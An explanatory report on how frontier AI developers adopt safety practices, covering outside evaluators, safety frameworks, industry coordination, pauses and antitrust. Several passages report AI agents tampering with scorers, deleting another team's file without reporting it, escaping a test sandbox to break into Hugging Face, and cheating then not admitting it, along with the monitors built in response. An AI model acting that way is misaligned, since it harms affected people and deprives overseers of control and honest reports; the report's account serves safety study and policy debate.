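Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's evidence included scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

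The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to verify.

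Rivalry can therefore help or hinder outside testing. Anthropic's pledge pushed OpenAI to let evaluators in, but fear of helping OpenAI gives Anthropic a reason to limit what evaluators publish. That fear could be sincere, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might well be dangerous in a race, but a company that simply wanted to keep its lead could give the same reason. The main protection against abuse is METR's right to disclose that a redaction affected its findings. The published extracts of OpenAI's older contracts contain no similar right.

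Keeping evaluators independent is another difficulty. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as an evaluator on 18 September, meets it less clearly because it also helps businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

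Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a different objection at a conference in October. According to EconoTimes, she argued that access isn't enough if evaluators lack the right expertise or use methods too inconsistent to produce comparable results.

### The White House accord and the other signatories

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

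1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

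The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Within 17 days of Amodei's essay, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had also promised outside assessment through the accord. The accord is weaker than his proposal because a company could apparently satisfy the third layer with an ordinary audit and keep the results private. None of the three appears to have announced evaluators with staff-like access by early December, so their lag is at least 12 weeks. Google and Meta had at least given METR non-public information for its risk report earlier in the year, but SpaceXAI had not taken part.

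In his November essay, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Without a law, the arrangement depends on each company's continued goodwill, including towards employees who talk to the evaluators.

Evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, and Anthropic lists speaking directly to employees among the main benefits of having evaluators inside the company. Employees who think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly will do so less often, however many documents the evaluators can open. The protocols OpenAI published on 16 November have sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes.

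## Which developers declined common safety practices, and why?

The companies that have not yet brought evaluators inside may be refusing or may just be slow. A holdout is a developer that declines, delays or only nominally adopts a practice most of its peers have taken up. There are four kinds of holdout.

| Kind of holdout | Example | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | DeepSeek, safety framework | It had published none by 3 June 2026 |
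| Adopted late | xAI, safety framework | It promised a final version by 10 May 2025 and published one on 20 August |
| Adopted on paper only | Mistral, safety framework | It promised in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025, and had not by 3 June 2026 |
| Adopted and then withdrew | Anthropic, implied promise to pause | It made the promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026 |

Anthropic is a borderline case of declining a common practice. It weakened its pledge to pause, but three rivals had also weakened theirs by the summer of 2026, so few peers still kept the stronger commitment.

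The June date is when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest AI Safety Index. Its staff gathered public documents and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Its panel then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that the panellists weighted themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. The Institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. This matters most for the four companies that did not answer.

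### xAI

xAI, now SpaceXAI, met the Seoul summit's deadline of February 2025 with a draft. xAI (2025) expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development" and planned an update within three months. The limits on dangerous abilities were blanks with suggested values, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and the best AI models scored 35.4%. A real limit of 15% would have required safeguards that held Grok, xAI's model, well below what rivals' models could already do.

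xAI missed its deadline for the update, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed (Çelebi 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, noted that Grok would also undress photographs of women when users asked. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied to critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI skipped disclosure rather than testing, but outsiders could not check.

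xAI (2025) dated its final policy 20 August, 102 days after the deadline, and published its first model card at about the same time. For the danger that a model might work against people, the company set one condition for release: the model had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. This test asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie and compares the two answers. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment anyway.

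Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, so indifference to its risks doesn't obviously explain xAI's choices. In 2023 he argued that the safest AI would be one that tries to understand the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. If he is right, a model's aims matter far more than a company's paperwork. That argument also gives xAI more reason than its rivals to be strict about honesty, but the company set a very loose limit on dishonesty.

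California's transparency law achieved some of what xAI's voluntary promise had not. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) updated its new framework, which it said complied with the law. By the following summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI fell from fourth place in the index to seventh.

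### Meta

The Institute's reviewers praised Meta's safety framework for its analysis of how a model could cause harm. They also found that Meta does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over release decisions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it has refused joint rules.

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back European businesses that build on frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts would harm innovation. Meta must still comply with the Act, but by refusing to sign it gave up the simplest way to show that it does.

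Meta took a similar position in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman and Musk supported him. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe, without calling for everyone else to do the same first.

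According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* (2026), Zuckerberg also argued that companies that neglect alignment could lose users to systems that people trust more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, who has said that AI companies should run as fast as they can. However, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg thought companies could pause on their own over safety concerns.

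There is good evidence that liability puts pressure on companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and the Institute's reviewers mention a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety. Liability gives companies much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of $1 billion. Fear of lawsuits would not persuade it to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society's expected net gain would be $7 billion.

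Zuckerberg's position also has a legal argument behind it. An agreement between competitors to slow down looks like a cartel that limits output, and it would let the leaders keep their lead. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, noted that plaintiffs were making much the same argument in a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals. This is a strong objection to an agreement about speed, but a weak reason for declining to adopt a rival's testing method or publish a fuller report, since a company can do either on its own. Meta seems to have accepted part of this distinction, because two weeks after Zuckerberg's post it signed the White House accord, which commits it to outside assessment and regular meetings about standards.

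Self-interest may explain some of this, since a slowdown would hurt a company trying to catch up more than it would hurt the leaders. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Musk's company was also behind and he supported Amodei.

### Is open release a substitute?

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models. Zuckerberg made the fullest safety case for doing so in a July 2024 essay. He argued that people find and fix an open model's faults sooner because anyone can inspect it. He also argued that wide access stops a few companies or governments from controlling the technology, and lets well-resourced defenders use the same models as attackers.

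This is a good argument as far as outside testing is concerned. METR needed months of negotiation and Anthropic's permission to study unreleased Claude models, while academics and start-ups have examined the internals of Llama and DeepSeek's R1 without needing permission. An open model can also be tested again years later, and its developer can't redact the findings.

Releasing a model openly is a much weaker substitute for the other common practices. Outsiders can inspect the model only after release, when the developer can no longer recall it if they find a dangerous ability. Anyone who downloads it can also train away its refusals. Scaling policies therefore put the check before release. Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

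### Mistral

Mistral has the widest gap between what it has signed and what it has published. It signed the Seoul commitments and the European code, but by June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, it had not published one. It also came last in the index. Frameworks under the code go to regulators, not the public, so Mistral may have written one that outsiders can't see, though that would not meet the Seoul commitment.

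Mistral's leaders have two objections to the whole approach. The first is that the risks are speculative. The Institute found that they consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it, and in April 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told The New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God. The second is that governments should regulate applications rather than models, as Mensch had argued during the negotiations over the AI Act. On this view, the law should treat models like programming languages, which it leaves alone while punishing the malicious software people write with them.

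This objection was easier to defend in 2024, before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face with no criminal directing it. A rule that covers only applications would not have covered that breach, because it happened during testing. The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where Anthropic's long laboratory trial gave unclear results. The Institute also found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm.

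Mistral's other objection is that rules favour big companies. In July 2025 it joined ASML, Airbus and dozens of other European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A safety and compliance team that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 10% at one that earns $200 million. But writing a framework costs much less than training a frontier model, and companies far from the frontier, such as Naver and G42, have written one.

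### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

None of the three Chinese developers in the index had published a framework of its own. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul, so, like Mistral, it had adopted the practice on paper. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not make that promise, but in December 2024 they and 15 other Chinese companies, including Z.ai, made domestic commitments on testing and transparency.

These Chinese companies rarely explain their choices in public. Their strongest defense is that the government already requires what Western companies do voluntarily. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company that answers to a regulator before launch has less need to publish voluntary commitments. The Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not mark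 companies down just for writing fewer documents. The reviewers still concluded that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected the regulations the companies operate under, and one called deference to the state "complete passivity" as a plan for highly advanced AI. China's assessments have focused on illegal and politically sensitive content, so they have covered only part of what a scaling policy is meant to address.

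Chinese research institutes have published more on safety than the companies have. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, released a framework with red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines as early warnings. The laboratory also tested recent models for abilities such as cyberattack, deception and self-replication, and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, and other models (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared the safety of seven Chinese and American systems. The team, mostly from Fudan University or the Shanghai Innovation Institute, argued that nobody could tell whether safety had kept up with ability, partly because earlier tests each covered one kind of input or threat. Alibaba or DeepSeek could use this work to write a policy,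 but neither is required to follow it.

DeepSeek also reported on safety late, releasing R1 in January 2025 and publishing safety tests with its article in *Nature* that September. It rated the model's safety as moderate without an external filter, about the same as GPT-4o's, and much better with one. It advised other companies running the model to add their own filters.

### Late reports from the leaders

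Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card 22 days later. Fuller test results did not appear until the end of April. Google had explained that it considered the release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google delayed its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that the model was unfinished. Both explanations have some merit. A report on an unfinished model goes out of date quickly, and a full set of dangerous-capability tests is wasteful for a model weaker than one the company has already tested. But each company decides for itself which of its models count as unfinished or non-frontier, and members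 of the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before they could read anything official about its safety.

xAI took 42 days to publish a card for Grok 4, so it was about three weeks slower than Google. The larger difference is that Google had a record of earlier reports and xAI had none. The Institute also criticised a delay at OpenAI that release dates don't show. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers had finished their work only after the company's own staff had been using a model widely for some time.

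### Do holdouts' models behave worse?

The Institute graded companies' frameworks separately from the harm their products do. The harm grade combines safety test scores with incidents, privacy and military use.

| Developer | Published framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
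| Meta | Yes | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Companies with better grades for their safety frameworks generally also got better grades on current harms. Converted to numbers, the two sets of grades have a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a rough guide because it covers only nine companies, and a reviewer who graded both areas may have let their view of one affect their grade for the other. Z.ai and Alibaba are clear exceptions, since they have no framework but did better on current harms than Meta, which has one.

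On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a more direct measure, a test of reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Agents do ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

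InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, were near the bottom of the ranking, as were open-weight models from Z.ai, the Chinese developer Moonshot and NVIDIA. NVIDIA has published a safety framework, but Z.ai has not.

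Each scenario has at least five runs, so one extra cheat could move a model's score by as much as 0.8 points. The gap between Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, therefore means little, but a gap of 50 points can't be chance.

Google's results are the best reason not to blame cheating on a developer's declining common safety practices. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and a third model in 62.8%, though all three were under the same safety framework. How a company trains a particular model evidently matters a great deal, and a framework about weapons and cyberattacks was unlikely to stop an agent from taking shortcuts on office work.

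The frameworks come closer to covering filters against misuse, and Google did poorly on those too. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were far cheaper to break.

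Early adopters' models also misbehave. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model Britain's AI Security Institute had tested for cheating on cyber tasks sometimes cheated, and that most did not admit it afterwards. All the models named in the article came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The tracker could help test Zuckerberg's claim that customers will abandon companies whose models they can't trust. Before December, a business choosing an agent had little way of knowing that one cheated sixty times as often as another. If buyers start to leave Grok and Gemini Flash for that reason, his prediction will have held, at least for a fault that customers can see.

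## Do rivals share safety knowledge and learn from each other's accidents?

A developer that publishes little may still share safety knowledge with its rivals privately. The largest American developers have had a formal body for doing so since 2023. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested whether they also learn from each other's failures.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

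Most of what the Forum publishes is guidance drawn from its members' existing practice, so it helps latecomers more than leaders. It released early best practices for safety tests in 2024, and later reports covered the components of a safety framework, biological risk thresholds, and third-party assessments.

The private side of its work is potentially more useful. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

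- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale

Rivals have a good reason to share the first two. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a warning can protect the recipient, and the sender gives up almost nothing by sharing it. Information about capabilities is more sensitive because it can reveal how far ahead a company is. The members keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't count the warnings, tell whether any prevented an accident, or calculate an adoption lag for anything that spreads this way.

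### Talks between the three leaders

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited airlines as an industry whose companies help each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work therefore began before Amodei's essay of 12 September. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the essay as asking companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

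OpenAI's representatives later told reporters that they had also discussed pausing development with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents.

The three companies also plan a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Their chief executives had each proposed a different kind of oversight body that summer. Amodei proposed a government agency that could block releases from its first day, which Axios compared to the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman wanted the United States to lead an international forum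 similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, which the American brokerage industry pays for and the federal government oversees.

The planned body is closest to Hassabis's idea, but without the federal overseer. The companies can set it up without waiting for Congress. However, it could not compel developers that stayed outside, and those are the ones whose practices most need to change.

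### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the models had been trying to score well on the task and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

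Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute. It kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments, which can encourage reward hacking. Meta disclosed an incident too. Rivals that train their models in similar ways ran into the same failure within weeks of each other.

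| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Disclosed the Hugging Face breach |
| Late July | Anthropic | Reported two incidents involving its own models |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a pause in some training, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
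| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model from November to at least January |

### Did anyone learn from a rival?

The clearest sign of learning would be a developer that changed its practice after a rival's accident, before having a similar one itself. Anthropic does not quite fit, because its pause followed its own incidents. In its first public reaction to OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said that its own safety guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later it disclosed a pause of its own, which had lasted several weeks and so had probably begun before or around the time of that statement.

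OpenAI's announcement may still have made Anthropic more willing to disclose its pause. Both companies also faced pressure from their own employees, who had signed July's petition for a way to slow frontier development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the petition.

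The two companies introduced similar controls:

- OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams to worrying activity. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the system halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

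Anthropic's system intervenes before anyone has reviewed the case, which would leave a fast-moving agent less time to do damage. OpenAI gives its staff up to half an hour to review a case first, so a false alarm interrupts less work. Both approaches are now published, so each company can study the other's.

Anthropic's restriction on internet traffic had been public for 20 days when OpenAI began its second pause, which also concerned a model reaching the internet. OpenAI had tightened its own network controls in August. It's unclear whether Anthropic's rule would have prevented the September incident. In November, after this second failure, OpenAI said its frontier training now ran with no live internet access, which moved it closer to Anthropic's practice.

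Anthropic's response also took resources from product development. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. But Nolan reported that the engineers began moving in April, so the reassignment can't have been a reaction to OpenAI's breach.

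Gizmodo argued that calls for a slowdown let the companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify. No other frontier developer appears to have announced a comparable pause in training by early December.

Outside investigators may have passed more of the lessons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to examine their incidents, so one group could compare two failures that neither company could fully study alone. No public system yet requires developers to report incidents to their rivals.

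### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing, and OpenAI published a shorter post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, saw Amodei as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
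| Main limit | A wait before a new model may help improve its successors | A ceiling on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which can rise over time |
| Condition for crossing a capability threshold | Matching gains in safety and security | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |
| Proposed measure | Days since the model finished training, for the wait | Perplexity |
| Enforcement | Federal law, with testers able to block training and release | None named |
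| What the company has done itself | A 14-day wait, a delay of at least six weeks and a pause in general releases of new frontier models | The September pause, and publishing its perplexity scores |

Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting any model that beats the best so far work on improving later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors.

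Suppose the next model needs 60 days of research at the current pace, and the new model would double that pace. Without a wait, the research takes 30 days. With a 14-day wait, it takes 37, because 14 days pass at the old pace and the remaining 46 days' worth takes 23. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait would raise the total from 6 days to 18.6. A 60-day wait would keep the total at 60 days in both cases. Anthropic's rule therefore slows research only a little at the roughly twofold speed-up that METR reported in November, but would slow it more if AI research becomes much faster. The rule also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which work counts as safety research, though METR's staff inside the company may be able to check.

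OpenAI's proposal needs a way to compare models from different companies. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model gave the four words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The fourth root of 1/64 is about 0.354, and 1 divided by that gives a perplexity of about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely words.

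Perplexity is a single number that each developer can calculate before post-training. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and nobody has trained on it. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of ability that caused the Hugging Face breach. Publishing the scores also shows everyone who is ahead, which is dangerous information in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race.

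Parekh noted that Amodei credited OpenAI for the measure, and Reece thought OpenAI clearly wanted Anthropic to publish its scores too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

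Both companies want rules that bind their rivals as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But they argued that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Suppose a company is 13 weeks ahead and delays its next model by six. Its lead falls to seven weeks if it acts alone and stays at 13 if its rival also delays by six. An agreement would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of caution, but it would also make customers of both companies wait, which makes competition law relevant.

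### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it matters a great deal whether a company acted alone.

| Conduct | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety method or an account of an accident | Lawful |
| Deciding alone to pause training | Lawful |
| Researching safety or writing technical standards with rivals | Usually lawful, if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition |
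| Telling rivals about unreleased products or launch dates | Risky, because it can help companies coordinate |
| Agreeing with rivals to delay models | Possibly illegal, because it limits what customers can buy |

An agreement among AI developers to slow down may violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that a group can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, although a court might treat a short delay to fix a known fault differently.

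On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement on slowing AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Their case rests on the company leaders' public support for a slowdown. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, writing that "we need to pace the frontier".

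The subscribers need more evidence than the leaders' similar statements, because American courts don't treat parallel behaviour as proof of an agreement. The pauses also differed in timing and length, which suggests separate decisions. OpenAI's acknowledgement that it discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google is more awkward for the defendants, though companies can discuss a pause without agreeing to one.

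Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one, and Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. Both positions make sense, because developers can already share methods and accident reports, as they did through the Forum, but an agreement on pace would be much harder to defend without permission.

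Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The bill would reduce the legal risk of exchanges like the Forum's, but it would not give companies the right to agree on a slowdown. Congress created a similar antitrust exemption for information about cyberattacks in 2015. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

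Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Would joint rules shut out smaller firms?

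Critics suspect that the leaders want rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

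Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the regulations Anthropic had supported exempted developers with low revenue or training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). His November proposals likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier.

That is a good answer for start-ups, which would escape the rules. It's less reassuring for a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders, because it would reach the threshold before it had their revenue. His answer also concerns legislation, which elected officials can amend. They would have no such power over a private standards body that three market leaders design and run, and its technical requirements could favour methods the leaders already use. Smaller developers would have more protection if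 they had votes in the body and could read its standards and the evidence behind them.

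## Why do some safety methods spread in months while others stall?

The table lists ten methods, starting with the one a rival took up soonest. Each lag is the number of months from a method's first public description to the first public evidence that a rival used it. The last column uses the five levels of adoption: studying a method, training with it, using it in a released model, promising it, and being legally bound to it.

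| Method | Origin | First rival to use it | Lag in months | Level that rival reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| AI judge applying written standards | Anthropic, December 2022 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | 3 | 4 |
| Filters that work from written safety rules | Anthropic, January 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 3 | 3 |
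| DPO | Stanford University, May 2023 | Mistral, December 2023 | 7 | 3 |
| Published principles for a released model | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | 12 | 4 |
| System card | OpenAI, April 2022 | Anthropic, July 2023 | 15 | 3 |
| RLHF for language models | OpenAI, September 2019 | Anthropic, April 2022 | 31 | 2 |
| Risk reports covering all of a developer's models | Anthropic, February 2026 | None by December 2026 | At least 10 | None |
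| Sparse autoencoders | Anthropic, October 2023 | None in routine safety checks by December 2026 | At least 38 | 1 |

The table makes the industry look faster than it is because it counts only the time until the first rival adopted each method. OpenAI published a scaling policy three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months, Meta took 17, and Mistral still had none after 33. OpenAI may also have developed its AI judge independently, in which case that lag doesn't show how quickly the method spread.

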